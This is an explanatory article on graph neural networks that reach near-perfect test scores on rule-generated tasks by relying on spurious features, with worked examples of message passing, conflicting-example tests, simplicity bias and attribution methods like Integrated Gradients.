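# Graph neural networks that score well on rule-generated tasks while using features outside the rule

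## What is a rule-generated task, and when does a graph network use a feature outside the rule?

A graph neural network (GNN) takes as input a graph, which is a set of nodes and the edges between them, and updates each node's state from the states of its neighbours. Chemists use GNNs to predict properties of molecules, and *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) lists many other uses, including recommendation, traffic forecasting and fraud detection. A good test score does not show which properties of the input a trained network's predictions depend on. One way to find out is to train the network on a rule-generated task, in which the labels are computed from the input by a rule the experimenter knows, and then check whether the network follows that rule. In several experiments since 2019, some networks had near-perfect test scores but did not follow the rule.

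Much of the interest in this question comes from drug discovery. A network that predicts which molecules bind to a protein is more useful to a chemist if it also shows which parts of the molecule cause the binding. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2019) tried to identify such mechanisms from trained networks in *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry*. This approach can mislead chemists if the network's output depends on a fragment that only tends to occur alongside the real cause. The same dependence also makes predictions less reliable on new kinds of input. Chemists use expert judgement to pick molecules for binding tests, so the tested molecules can have regularities that the trillions of candidates in a computer search do not share.

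### Message passing and readout

In the graph of a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. Each node starts with a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it. A category such as atom type or colour is usually represented by a one-hot vector, which has one position per category, with a 1 in the position that applies and 0 everywhere else. With two colours, grey is (1, 0) and red is (0, 1).

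The network then runs a few rounds of message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models fit one pattern. For a node v with state h(v), one round is

m(v) = Σ M( h(v), h(u), e(v,u) ), summed over all neighbours u of v

new h(v) = U( h(v), m(v) )

Here e(v,u) holds the features of the edge, such as the bond type. The function M turns a neighbour's state into a message, and U combines the summed messages with the node's own state. Training adjusts the numbers inside M and U. Every node uses the same two functions, so one network can process graphs of any size. The sum does not depend on the order of the neighbours. Neither would an average or a maximum, but Bahi points out that an average loses the number of neighbours and a maximum loses everything except the largest value.

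Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, proposed a simple version in which each node adds its own state, with an adjustable weight, to the sum of its neighbours' states and passes the result through a small neural network. With the weight set to 1 and the small network left out, the update is

new h(v) = h(v) + Σ h(u), summed over all neighbours u of v

In a row of three connected nodes, a–b–c, node a is red, with vector (0, 1), and nodes b and c are grey, each with vector (1, 0). In the first round, b adds its own vector to those of a and c and gets (2, 1).

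| Node | Neighbours | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (red) | b | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 2) |
| b (grey) | a, c | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (5, 2) |
| c (grey) | b | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (4, 1) |
| Sum | | (2, 1) | (5, 2) | (12, 5) |

After one round, the state of c still has a 0 in the red position because c and a are not neighbours. After two rounds, the information that a is red has reached c through b. In general, after k rounds, a node's state can include information only from nodes up to k edges away.

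A prediction about the whole graph needs one more step, the readout, which turns all the node states into a single output. The readout can be just the sum in the last row of the table, followed by a final layer that converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose this final layer gives the first number no weight and outputs a high score whenever the second number is above 0.5. The second number is 0 in every graph without a red node and at least 1 in every graph with one, so this small network detects red nodes whatever the shape of the graph.

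### Labels computed by a rule

One molecular rule, "fluoride and carbonyl", labels a molecule positive if it contains both a fluorine atom and a carbonyl group (a carbon atom with a double bond to an oxygen atom), and negative otherwise. A program assigns each label by searching the molecule for the two fragments. Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, trained networks on this rule with data that McCloskey and colleagues had built. The dataset holds 1,200 molecules for each of the four combinations (both fragments, fluoride only, carbonyl only, neither), with about a tenth of each group held out of training. Because the groups are equal in size, knowing whether a molecule contains fluoride doesn't help predict whether it contains carbonyl. But the dataset is balanced only for these two fragments, so any other fragment can still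 be more common in positive molecules than in negative ones.

Labels computed from a rule have no noise, so a network that disagrees with one is wrong. If the label came from a laboratory test of binding, the disagreement could instead be due to measurement error. The rule also determines the ground-truth nodes of every graph, which are the nodes it refers to, in this case the fluorine atom and the carbon and oxygen of the carbonyl. A program can compare these nodes with the output of an attribution method, which scores each node's contribution to one prediction. With images or text, as Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues note, somebody has to judge which parts of an input ought to matter, and such judgements are expensive and unreliable. Rule-generated tasks are less realistic, however, since real binding may follow far more complicated rules, or rules that nobody has guessed.

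Other rules depend only on the shape of the graph, through motifs, which are small subgraphs whose presence can decide the label. In the BAMultiShapes dataset, which *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) uses as a test, the motifs are a "house" (a square with a triangle for a roof), a wheel and a grid. A graph belongs to class 1 if it contains at least two of the three. A rule can also label single nodes. *GnnXemplar* (2025) describes the BA-Shapes graph as 80 houses attached to a random base graph of 300 nodes, with some random edges added. The task is to predict each node's role in a house.

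### A triangle and a red node

An invented example will serve in what follows. A graph is positive if and only if it contains a triangle, three nodes that are all neighbours of one another. Nodes are red or grey, and colour plays no part in the rule. In the data, though, nearly every triangle comes with a red node somewhere in the graph, and graphs without a triangle hardly ever have one. Let there be 1,000 graphs:

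| The graph contains | Number of graphs | Label by the rule | Output of the red-node detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| a triangle and a red node | 495 | positive | positive |
| a triangle, no red node | 5 | positive | negative |
| a red node, no triangle | 5 | negative | positive |
| neither | 495 | negative | negative |

Published data come close to this. In *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) attached motifs to random graphs so that the motif determined the label. They then added a purple node to the training graphs of one class and a cyan node to those of the other. They made this signal easy to pick up by using a value of 100 in the added node's vector, where other colours had a 1. Most of their networks scored near chance on test graphs without these nodes.

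Plain message passing cannot always detect triangles. It cannot distinguish a ring of six grey nodes from two separate triangles of grey nodes. In both graphs, every node starts with the same state and has exactly two neighbours with that state, so all the states remain equal after any number of rounds and the readout is the same. Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020) proved in *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* that for every connected pattern of three or more nodes, there are two graphs that contain different numbers of copies of the pattern but that no plain message-passing network can separate. They also note that such pairs are rare. The triangle-rule example assumes that the data contain none, so that training could lead a network to learn the rule.

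### What it means to rely on a spurious feature

A spurious feature is a property of the input that the rule does not mention but that correlates with the label in the data. Some papers call it a shortcut or a confounder. The red node is one example. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) gives a similar example from text, where reviews that mention pizza tend to be positive and reviews that mention sushi negative, although swapping the dish would not change the reviewer's opinion. Such a feature is informative about the label but does not influence it. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) distinguishes spurious features from others by the effect of adding them to an input. Adding a dog's face to a picture without one changes the correct label to "dog", whereas adding grass leaves the label unchanged.

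Whether a feature is spurious depends on the rule and the data. Whether a network relies on it is a separate matter, and the definition here adapts one by Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to a variable Z if setting Z to any other value, with all else fixed, leaves the prediction unchanged: f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. For a rule r, a network f and a spurious feature s, reliance is the failure of that condition where the rule's label stays put. The network relies on s if there are graphs G and G′ that differ only in s, with

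r(G) = r(G′) but f(G) ≠ f(G′).

The check for the triangle rule is to take a graph with a triangle and one red node and change the red node to grey. The triangle is still there, so the correct label is still positive, but the red-node detector now outputs a negative. The recolored graph is a conflicting example, an input for which the spurious feature and the rule give different labels. The two middle rows of the table contain the ten conflicting examples in the data.

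Veitch and colleagues worked with text and relied on statistical signs of invariance, because the altered version of a document usually does not exist and is hard to produce automatically. On a rule-generated task, the experimenter can edit the graph, reapply the rule and rerun the network. This is harder with molecules than with coloured nodes, because removing a fragment also changes the number of atoms and the bonds around the gap, and one edit may not show which of these changes moved the prediction. Reliance also varies in degree. A recolouring may flip the predicted label or only shift the score a little, and it may do so in most graphs or in a few.

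Errors can look like reliance on a spurious feature. In *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019) trained networks to count triangles and then tested them on larger graphs, where one network's accuracy fell from 66% to 30%. The drop shows that the network did not learn a counting method that works at any size, but not that its output depended on a particular feature outside the rule. The number of neighbours of each node is a candidate, since Knyazev and colleagues added it as an input feature after the task proved hard, but only a comparison of graphs with equal triangle counts and different neighbour counts could settle whether the network relied on it. Conversely, a network can rely on a spurious feature and make no errors if the test set has no examples where the feature and the rule give different answers.

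A network may also compute the rule itself by an unexpected method. One can count triangles by checking every set of three nodes. One can also use a formula that Knyazev and colleagues give, which writes the graph as a matrix A, with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere, then adds up the diagonal of A³ and divides by six. The diagonal counts the three-step walks that return to their starting node, and each triangle produces six of them, from three starting nodes in two directions. The two methods have few steps in common, but they give the same count on every graph, so a network that used the matrix formula would be following the rule. This is a much stronger property than that of the red-node detector, which agrees with the rule on 99% of one collection of graphs.

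Some graphs contain more evidence than the rule requires. McCloskey and colleagues give the rule "phenyl or alkyne or alcohol", which names three chemical groups. If a molecule has all three, a network that responds only to the phenyl has a sufficient reason for its answer. So does a network that responds to one of two triangles when the rule requires only one. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) formalizes this idea with the prime implicant, a part of the graph that guarantees the prediction no matter how much of the rest is kept, and that contains no smaller part with the same guarantee. One graph can have several prime implicants. A network that responded only to phenyl in every molecule would wrongly reject molecules that have an alcohol but neither of the other two groups. It would be using an incomplete version of the rule, but phenyl would not be a spurious feature, because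 the rule includes it.

### Held-out test sets and Model AUC

Experimenters usually judge a trained network on a held-out test set, a group of examples kept out of training. This detects memorisation, since a network that had only stored its training examples would fail on new ones. The training and test sets usually come from a random split of one collection, so they share whatever regularities the collection has.

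McCloskey and colleagues summarise performance on the held-out set with the Model AUC. The network gives each graph a score, and a threshold turns scores into labels. A curve plots the share of positives that the network correctly accepts against the share of negatives that it wrongly accepts, at every possible threshold. The AUC is the area under this curve, and it equals the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.6 and two negatives score 0.7 and 0.1, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1.0, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

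The red-node detector gives each graph one of two scores, high or low. If a positive and a negative are drawn at random from the 1,000 graphs, the probability that the positive has a red node and the negative has none is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, and the detector ranks these pairs correctly. The two scores tie with probability 0.0198, and ties count as half, which adds 0.0099. The Model AUC is therefore 0.99, even though the network's output does not depend on triangles and is wrong on every conflicting example. A random test set of 100 of these graphs would contain one conflicting example on average.

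## How can a network score almost perfectly without learning the rule?

The red-node detector has a Model AUC of 0.99 because only ten of the 1,000 graphs are conflicting examples. On all the others, the agreeing examples, colour and the rule give the same label. If c is the share of conflicting examples in a test set, then

accuracy = (1 − c) × accuracy on agreeing examples + c × accuracy on conflicting examples

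If a larger collection of 10,000 graphs contains 50 conflicting ones, then c = 0.005. The red-node detector is right on every agreeing graph and wrong on every conflicting one, so its accuracy is 0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 0 = 99.5%. A network that detects triangles but makes a random mistake on one graph in 200 also scores 99.5%. On a test set of only conflicting graphs, the red-node detector would score 0%, while the triangle detector would still score about 99.5%.

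A score above 1 − c shows that the network got some conflicting examples right. Agreeing examples can contribute at most 99.5 percentage points here, so a network that scores 99.8% must have gained at least 0.3 points from conflicting examples, which means it got at least 60% of them right. But getting all of the conflicting examples right instead of none raises the score by only half a point.

### How many conflicting examples a test needs

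Accuracy on conflicting examples alone separates the two networks, provided there are enough of these examples. A network with a true error rate of p has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of making no errors on n independent conflicting examples. If it makes none, setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit of the error rate with 95% confidence, which is about 3/n because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. A network that makes no errors on 50 examples could therefore still have an error rate of up to 6%, while 300 examples without an error lower the limit to 1%.

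A random test set of 1,000 graphs from the collection above has only about five conflicting examples. Getting all five right is compatible with an error rate of 45% on such examples, according to the exact formula (the approximation is poor for such a small n). Random sampling would need about 60,000 test graphs to produce 300 conflicting examples. On a rule-generated task, the experimenter can instead create them by recolouring the nodes of 300 graphs.

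The experimenter needs to score graphs with a triangle but no red node separately from graphs with a red node but no triangle. A network that outputs a positive for any graph with either feature classifies all of the first group correctly and all of the second group incorrectly. It would pass if the experimenter made conflicting examples only by recolouring graphs with triangles. The experimenter also has to know which feature to test, since 300 graphs in which colour conflicts with the rule may not expose a network that relies on the number of edges.

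### Random splits and balanced datasets

A random split of the 10,000 graphs into 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing puts about 40 conflicting examples in the training set and ten in the test set, or about 0.5% of each. Cross-validation, which repeats the split so that every graph is tested once, has the same weakness. A larger sample from the same source would contain more conflicting examples, but the red-node detector would still score 99.5%.

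A random split does expose coincidental correlations that exist only in the training sample. Zhang and Dai (2026), in *SCL-GNN*, give the example of a network of researchers in which being a student happens to correlate with studying AI. They argue that GNNs learn such correlations and lose accuracy even on test data from the same distribution. The red node is harder to detect because its correlation with the label comes from the source of the data, so it appears in the test split too.

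In *Debiasing Graph Neural Networks via Learning Disentangled Causal Substructure*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained three common types of GNN on images of handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, each converted into a graph of at most 75 patches. The "bias degree", which ranged from 0.8 to 0.95 in training, was the share of each digit's images that had that digit's assigned colour. The rest had a random colour. On test graphs with the same bias, accuracy was close to the bias degree and rose with it, as one would expect if the networks relied mostly on the background. On test graphs whose colours were unrelated to the digits, accuracy dropped sharply as the training bias increased. The networks had still learned something about the digits' shapes.

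A network can score well without learning the rule even when the dataset is balanced on the features in the rule. Suppose that in the "fluoride and carbonyl" data, a third fragment occurred in 90% of the molecules with both fragments and in 10% of each of the other three groups. The groups would still be equal in size, but a network that used only the third fragment would be right on 1,080 of the 1,200 positives and 3,240 of the 3,600 negatives, an accuracy of 90%. Using several such fragments together could give a higher score. Balancing the third fragment as well would take eight groups, and balancing 20 fragments in every combination would take more than a million.

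### Why training favours the simpler predictor

A colour-based predictor scores 99.5%, but training will not necessarily produce one. Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly computes the loss, a measure of error, on a small batch of examples and changes each weight slightly to reduce it. Researchers call SGD's tendency to arrive at simple predictors simplicity bias.

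Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined a feature's simplicity for artificial data by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. Their simplest feature was a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one threshold separates them. In the more complex features, the two classes alternate in five or seven bands along the number line, which takes four or six thresholds. Each feature could predict the label perfectly by itself.

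Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network used by shuffling a feature's values across the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, but shuffling all the complex ones had no effect, even with 249 complex features and one simple feature. When the simple feature was removed, the networks reached 100% accuracy with the same amount of data, so they were able to learn the complex features. In another version, the simple feature could predict only 95% of labels while the seven-band features could predict all of them, but the networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95%.

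LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that training can lead a two-layer network to score almost perfectly without learning the rule. Each input is a list of d numbers, all 1 or −1. The rule is XOR on the first two, so the label is 1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label except in a share c of the examples. As d grows, the network's accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the third number equals the label and to 0 on the rest, provided that c shrinks fast enough. This holds even with about as many training examples as such a network needs to learn XOR when there is no spurious feature.

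The third number correlates with the label by itself, but neither of the first two does, because they determine the label only together. Early in training, the weight on the third number therefore grows exponentially. The network soon classifies the agreeing examples by a wide margin, so they add little to the loss, and learning slows down before the network has learned XOR. Training on the triangle rule seems likely to go similarly, since a node's colour is part of its input while a triangle depends on three nodes jointly, but the proof does not cover GNNs.

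The strength of the spurious signal matters too. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a linear model with two inputs, a core feature of strength β_c that always matches the label and a spurious feature of strength β_s. In terms of c, the spurious feature dominates learning if

β_s × (1 − 2c) > β_c

With c = 0.005, the feature outside the rule needs to be only about 1% stronger than the core feature, but with c = 0.25 it has to be more than twice as strong. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) makes a related distinction between how well a feature predicts the label and how available it is to the network, and varies the two separately. In images, for example, the size and colour of a background affected its availability. The network could rely on a highly available feature over one that predicted the label better.

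### When the simpler feature does not win

More data can change the outcome. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. For N examples, the cost in bits is

total cost = length of the predictor's description + N × average cost of encoding one label with the predictor

A simple predictor takes few bits to describe, but each label it fails to determine takes extra bits to encode. Suppose the red-node detector takes 1,000 bits to describe and a triangle detector takes 5,000. If colour conflicts with the rule in a fraction c = 0.005 of graphs, the red-node detector leaves an average of 0.045 bits of uncertainty per label, and the triangle detector leaves none. The triangle detector then gives the shorter total description after about 88,000 graphs. With c = 0.05, it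 does so after about 14,000. If there are no conflicting examples, the red-node detector always gives the shorter total.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured images of digits, which networks had to classify as below or above 5. As the training set grew, the networks switched from relying on colour to relying on shape, and they switched sooner when colour predicted the label less reliably. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually, not suddenly as the theory predicts. With still more data, the networks came to rely on watermarks, which were hard to learn but improved prediction beyond what shape allowed. Until then, simplicity bias had kept the networks from relying on this complex spurious feature. This second switch should not occur on a noise-free rule-generated task, because no feature predicts the labels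 better than the rule does.

LaBonte and Muthukumar also found preliminary evidence of a limit to their result. When c stays constant as d grows, the network seems to learn XOR eventually, but it keeps the spurious feature and ends up with separate groups of neurons for the two.

The training procedure also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, an optimizer that learns different features at more similar rates, on digit images with an added spurious pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, while Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

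Some of the original evidence is also in dispute. Shah and colleagues joined images of the digit 0 to images of cars, and images of the digit 1 to images of trucks, and reported that four large image networks relied entirely on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this task and finds, based on the top-ranked components of trained networks, that the networks generally do respond to the vehicle half. Both findings could be true if the networks extract information about the vehicle that has little effect on their output. Shah and colleagues only conjectured that their results apply more widely.

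Results for GNNs vary with the task. In the experiment by Younesian and colleagues with purple and cyan nodes, four types of GNN scored between 51% and 60% on the two-class test, an extreme case because the signal was amplified. On graphs of digits with misleading colours, three of the four types scored between 23% and 32%. Guessing among ten digits would give about 10%, so these three had learned part of the real pattern as well as the spurious one.

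### When the generator leaks the label

The program that generates the graphs can introduce a spurious feature by accident, as Tolmachev, Sakai and colleagues (2021) found in *Bermuda Triangles*. They built two tasks that depend only on the shape of the graph. For the first, the program made random graphs and deleted edges that belonged to triangles until each graph had one triangle or none. In the second, each graph contains two cliques of four nodes (groups in which every node is a neighbour of every other), and the label depends on whether the shortest path between the cliques is below a threshold.

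They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, on statistics that should not be enough to solve either task: the degrees of the nodes (their numbers of neighbours), the pairs of degrees at the two ends of each edge, and the total numbers of nodes and edges. A ring of six nodes and two separate triangles, for example, have identical statistics. Yet the classifier reached 87% on the triangle task and 82.5% on the clique task. A likely reason for the triangle result is that removing the last triangle takes at least one more deletion, which changes the degrees and the edge count. For the clique result, a likely reason is that bigger graphs have more room for long paths.

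Tolmachev and colleagues filtered the data to weaken these clues. They divided 200,000 candidate graphs into several equal parts, trained the classifier on some parts, and used it to predict the labels in the others. They repeated this with different parts until each graph had several predictions from classifiers that had not trained on it. A graph that the classifier always got right could probably be solved from the statistics alone, so they favoured graphs with at least one wrong prediction when they drew the final 10,000 training and 1,000 test graphs.

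They trained three types of GNN on the filtered data. GIN, by Xu and colleagues, adds up the neighbours' states. GCN and GAT combine them in other ways, and GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Network | Information given to each node | Triangles | Clique distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | none | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| GCN | degree | 75.7 | 83.2 |
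| GCN | degree and node ID | 80.4 | 83.4 |
| GIN | none | 74.1 | 97.0 |
| GIN | degree | 75.0 | 99.4 |
| GIN | degree and node ID | 70.5 | 100.0 |
| GAT | none | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| GAT | degree | 88.5 | 99.9 |
| GAT | degree and node ID | 94.1 | 100.0 |

Tolmachev and colleagues designed another network, based on the transformer architecture, that scored 100% on both tasks, so the filtered data were solvable. There are no GNN results for the unfiltered graphs, so the table does not show how much the filter lowered the GNNs' scores. A score of 75% on triangles also does not mean that the network detected any of them, because the filter targets only what a logistic regression can use, and a GNN may find more complicated clues in the same degrees. Favouring the classifier's mistakes could even introduce a new clue, because a statistic that used to indicate a triangle might now indicate its absence.

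### The same problem in logic puzzles

Some clues follow from the rule itself, unlike the leak in the triangle task, which a more careful generator might have avoided. Zhang, Li and colleagues studied such clues in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), using simple logic puzzles in English. Each puzzle lists some facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and asks whether a given statement follows. The researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018 that is small by current standards. They also worked out by hand a set of weights that solved every puzzle, which showed that BERT could solve them in principle.

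Zhang and colleagues used two programs to generate puzzles. One picked facts and rules at random and then computed the answer. The other assigned true or false to every statement first and then picked facts and rules to match. Both programs could produce every possible puzzle, but with different probabilities. On puzzles that took six steps of reasoning, BERT trained on the first program's output scored 95.5% on new puzzles from that program and 57.3% on puzzles from the other. BERT trained on a mixture of the two scored 95.6% on the mixture, but 55.2% on a slightly altered version of the second program's puzzles. Changing the program would not have affected a network that had learned to reason correctly.

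One of the clues was the number of rules in the puzzle. Adding a rule can never invalidate a proof, so puzzles with more rules are more likely to have the answer "true". The answer was "true" for 92.7% of the first program's puzzles with 80 rules. The same argument applies to graphs, since adding an edge never destroys a triangle. In a random graph with 20 nodes, the expected number of triangles is 0.14 if each pair of nodes is connected with probability 0.05, and 3.8 if the probability is 0.15. The number of edges will therefore correlate with the label in almost any collection of random graphs, unless the experimenter prevents it.

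Zhang and colleagues removed the clue by discarding puzzles until, for each number of rules up to 80, half the puzzles were true. They had to generate ten times as many puzzles to keep the dataset's size and its original mix of rule counts. The original BERT fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on balanced six-step puzzles, which is evidence that it had used the rule count. A BERT trained on balanced data scored 68.1% on the second program's six-step puzzles, up from 57.3% but still far from reliable.

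Other clues remained, such as the number of facts and the average length of a rule, and together they predicted the answer better than any of them alone. If a share p of the answers in a group of puzzles is true, balancing the group without shrinking it takes about 0.5/(1 − p) times as many puzzles. Of the puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% were true, so balancing them would take 5.5 times the data. Fixing the average rule length as well raised the share to 97.5% and the data needed to 20 times. When Zhang and colleagues also fixed the number of rules at 58, the share rose to 99.1% and the data needed to 55.6 times. These are minimum figures for one combination of values, and other combinations can be more unbalanced.

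## How do attribution methods show which parts of a graph a network used?

A test on conflicting examples works only for features that the experimenter has thought of. An attribution method scores every node, edge or feature of an input, so a high score on a red node would point to colour even if nobody had suspected it. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) applied such a method to a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that it spuriously associated the name "charles" with yes/no questions.

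### Why the gradient is not enough

Attribution can start with the gradient, which has one derivative ∂F/∂x_i for each input number x_i. The derivative measures how fast the output F changes when x_i changes slightly. In a linear model, the derivative is the weight of x_i, and multiplying it by x_i gives exactly what x_i adds to the output. But in a neural network, the derivative can be zero even for a feature that determines the output.

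This happens with the red-node detector on the row of three nodes a–b–c, where only a is red. After two rounds of message passing, the second number in the sum over nodes is

S = 5r(a) + 7r(b) + 5r(c)

where r(v) is the red entry in the starting vector of node v. Here S = 5. Let the output be S with a cap of 1, so that it is 1 for any graph with a red node and 0 for any other. Lowering r(a) from 1 to 0.99 lowers S to 4.95, but the output stays at 1. The derivative is therefore zero, although changing a to grey would reduce the output to 0.

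### Integrated Gradients, step by step

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to avoid this problem. The method compares the input x with a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of any signal, such as a black image. It follows the straight line from x′ to x and accumulates the gradients on the way. The point at a fraction α of the distance is x′ + α(x − x′), and the score of feature i is

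IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

One baseline for the detector gives all three nodes the vector (0, 0). At fraction α, the red entry of a is α and S is 5α. The output rises with slope 5 until α = 0.2 and is flat after that, so the integral is 5 × 0.2 = 1, and the red entry of a gets a score of 1. The red entries of b and c get 0 because they are the same in the baseline and the input, and the grey entries get 0 because the output does not depend on them.

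A computer replaces the integral with an average over m points:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i, summed over k = 1, …, m

With m = 4, all four points fall on the flat part, so the red entry of a gets 0. It gets 0.95 with m = 21 and 0.99 with m = 101. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%, though a translation network took 100 to 1,000.

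Users can check whether they have taken enough steps, because the exact scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′). To prove this, let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output along the line. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σ (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i, summed over all features i

Integrating the right side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the scores. Integrating the left side gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). The proof also covers networks with kinks, like the one at the detector's cap, as long as F is continuous and has a derivative almost everywhere.

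The scores depend only on the function F, not on how the network computes it. Two networks that count triangles by different methods get the same scores if they give the same output on every input, including the fractional inputs on the path.

### The baseline for a molecule

McCloskey and colleagues used Integrated Gradients in their study of binding rules. Their networks take features of atoms and of pairs of atoms as input, and their baseline sets all of these to zero. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues instead used a baseline that keeps the graph's shape and gives every node and edge the type "unspecified". Because this baseline has the same edges as the input, the scores can only divide up the effect of atom and bond types.

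Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near 0, so that the scores divide up the output itself. But when the network classifies a molecule as negative, F(x) is also near 0, so the scores add up to nearly zero and errors from the finite sum can dominate them. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues therefore aimed for a baseline output of 0.5 in the 2018 preprint of *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*. With that baseline, the scores add up to 0.47 for a molecule with an output of 0.97 and to −0.48 for one with an output of 0.02.

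A network won't necessarily output 0.5 on a zeroed molecule unless its training includes such molecules. McCloskey and colleagues built each training batch of 99 examples from 33 real molecules, 33 zeroed ones labelled positive and 33 zeroed ones labelled negative. When an input has each label half the time, the usual loss for an output p is −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.5. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues added blank copies of 20% of the positive molecules to the training data, with labels chosen at random.

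This extra training alters the network that the scores are meant to explain. Two thirds of the examples in the batches of 99 were not real molecules, but they helped set the weights that the network uses to process real ones. A network trained without them might rely on different features. A chemist who wants to explain an existing network has to retrain it or accept whatever it outputs on the baseline.

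Integrated Gradients scores atom pairs as well as atoms. To get one score per atom, McCloskey and colleagues split each pair's score equally between its two atoms. An atom with a score of 0.10 that belongs to two pairs with scores of 0.06 and 0.04 gets a total of 0.15. The separate scores can also be informative. In one molecule that Sundararajan and colleagues examined, pairs joined by a bond contributed 46% of the output and all other pairs −3%. In a related network, several atoms of one molecule had identical scores despite having different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to a flaw in the architecture, which made all atoms with the same type and the same numbers of each kind of bond contribute identically.

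### Equal scores for "both" and "either"

Let t be 1 if a graph contains a triangle and 0 if not, and let r be 1 if it contains a red node and 0 if not. The rule's label is t. Suppose one network computes F = t·r, which is 1 only if both features are present, and another computes F = t + r − t·r, which is 1 if at least one is present.

| The graph contains | Label by the rule | "Both" network, t·r | "Either" network, t + r − t·r |
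|---|---|---|---|
| a triangle and a red node | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a triangle, no red node | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a red node, no triangle | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a graph has both features and the baseline is t = r = 0, the straight path from the baseline to the graph has t = r = α. In the "both" network, the derivative with respect to t is r, so the score of t is ∫₀¹ α dα = 1/2. In the "either" network, the derivative is 1 − r, so the score is ∫₀¹ (1 − α) dα = 1/2. The same calculation gives r a score of 1/2 in each network.

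In each case, the score of 1/2 for r correctly shows that the output depends on colour, but it doesn't show how colour and triangles combine. That combination determines which graphs the network gets wrong. The "both" network fails on triangles without a red node, while the "either" network fails on red nodes without a triangle. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features or the logic of the network, and McCloskey and colleagues compare attributions to a first-order approximation of a complex function.

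The equal split also depends on the path. If t goes from 0 to 1 before r starts to change, the output of the "both" network rises only while r changes, so r gets a score of 1 and t gets 0. If r changes first, t gets 1 and r gets 0. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two interchangeable features with equal values. Even on the straight line, the scores depend on fractional inputs that no real graph has. For example, t²·r equals t·r on every graph, but its scores are 2/3 for t and 1/3 for r.

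Scores for pairs of features can distinguish the two networks. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe one way to compute such scores, Integrated Hessians, which amounts to applying Integrated Gradients a second time, to the scores themselves. In the "both" network, the score of t is t·r/2. On a graph with both features this equals 1/2, which the second application splits into 1/4 for t alone and 1/4 for the pair of t and r. In the "either" network, the score of t is t − t·r/2, which is also 1/2 on that graph but splits into 3/4 for t alone and −1/4 for the pair. A positive score for the pair means that the two features have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative score means that they partly duplicate each other.

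### Grad × Input and SmoothGrad

Grad × Input uses only the gradient at the input itself:

score_i = x_i × ∂F(x)/∂x_i

Sarpong and Commey note that multiplying the gradient by the input is Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and a single step. For a one-hot vector, this keeps only the derivative for the node's category. The method takes little compute, but the scores need not add up to the output. On a graph with a triangle and a red node, t and r each get 1 in the "both" network, for a total of 2 when the output is 1. In the "either" network, each gets 0, because a small change to one feature has no effect while the other is present. Every node also gets 0 in the capped red-node detector.

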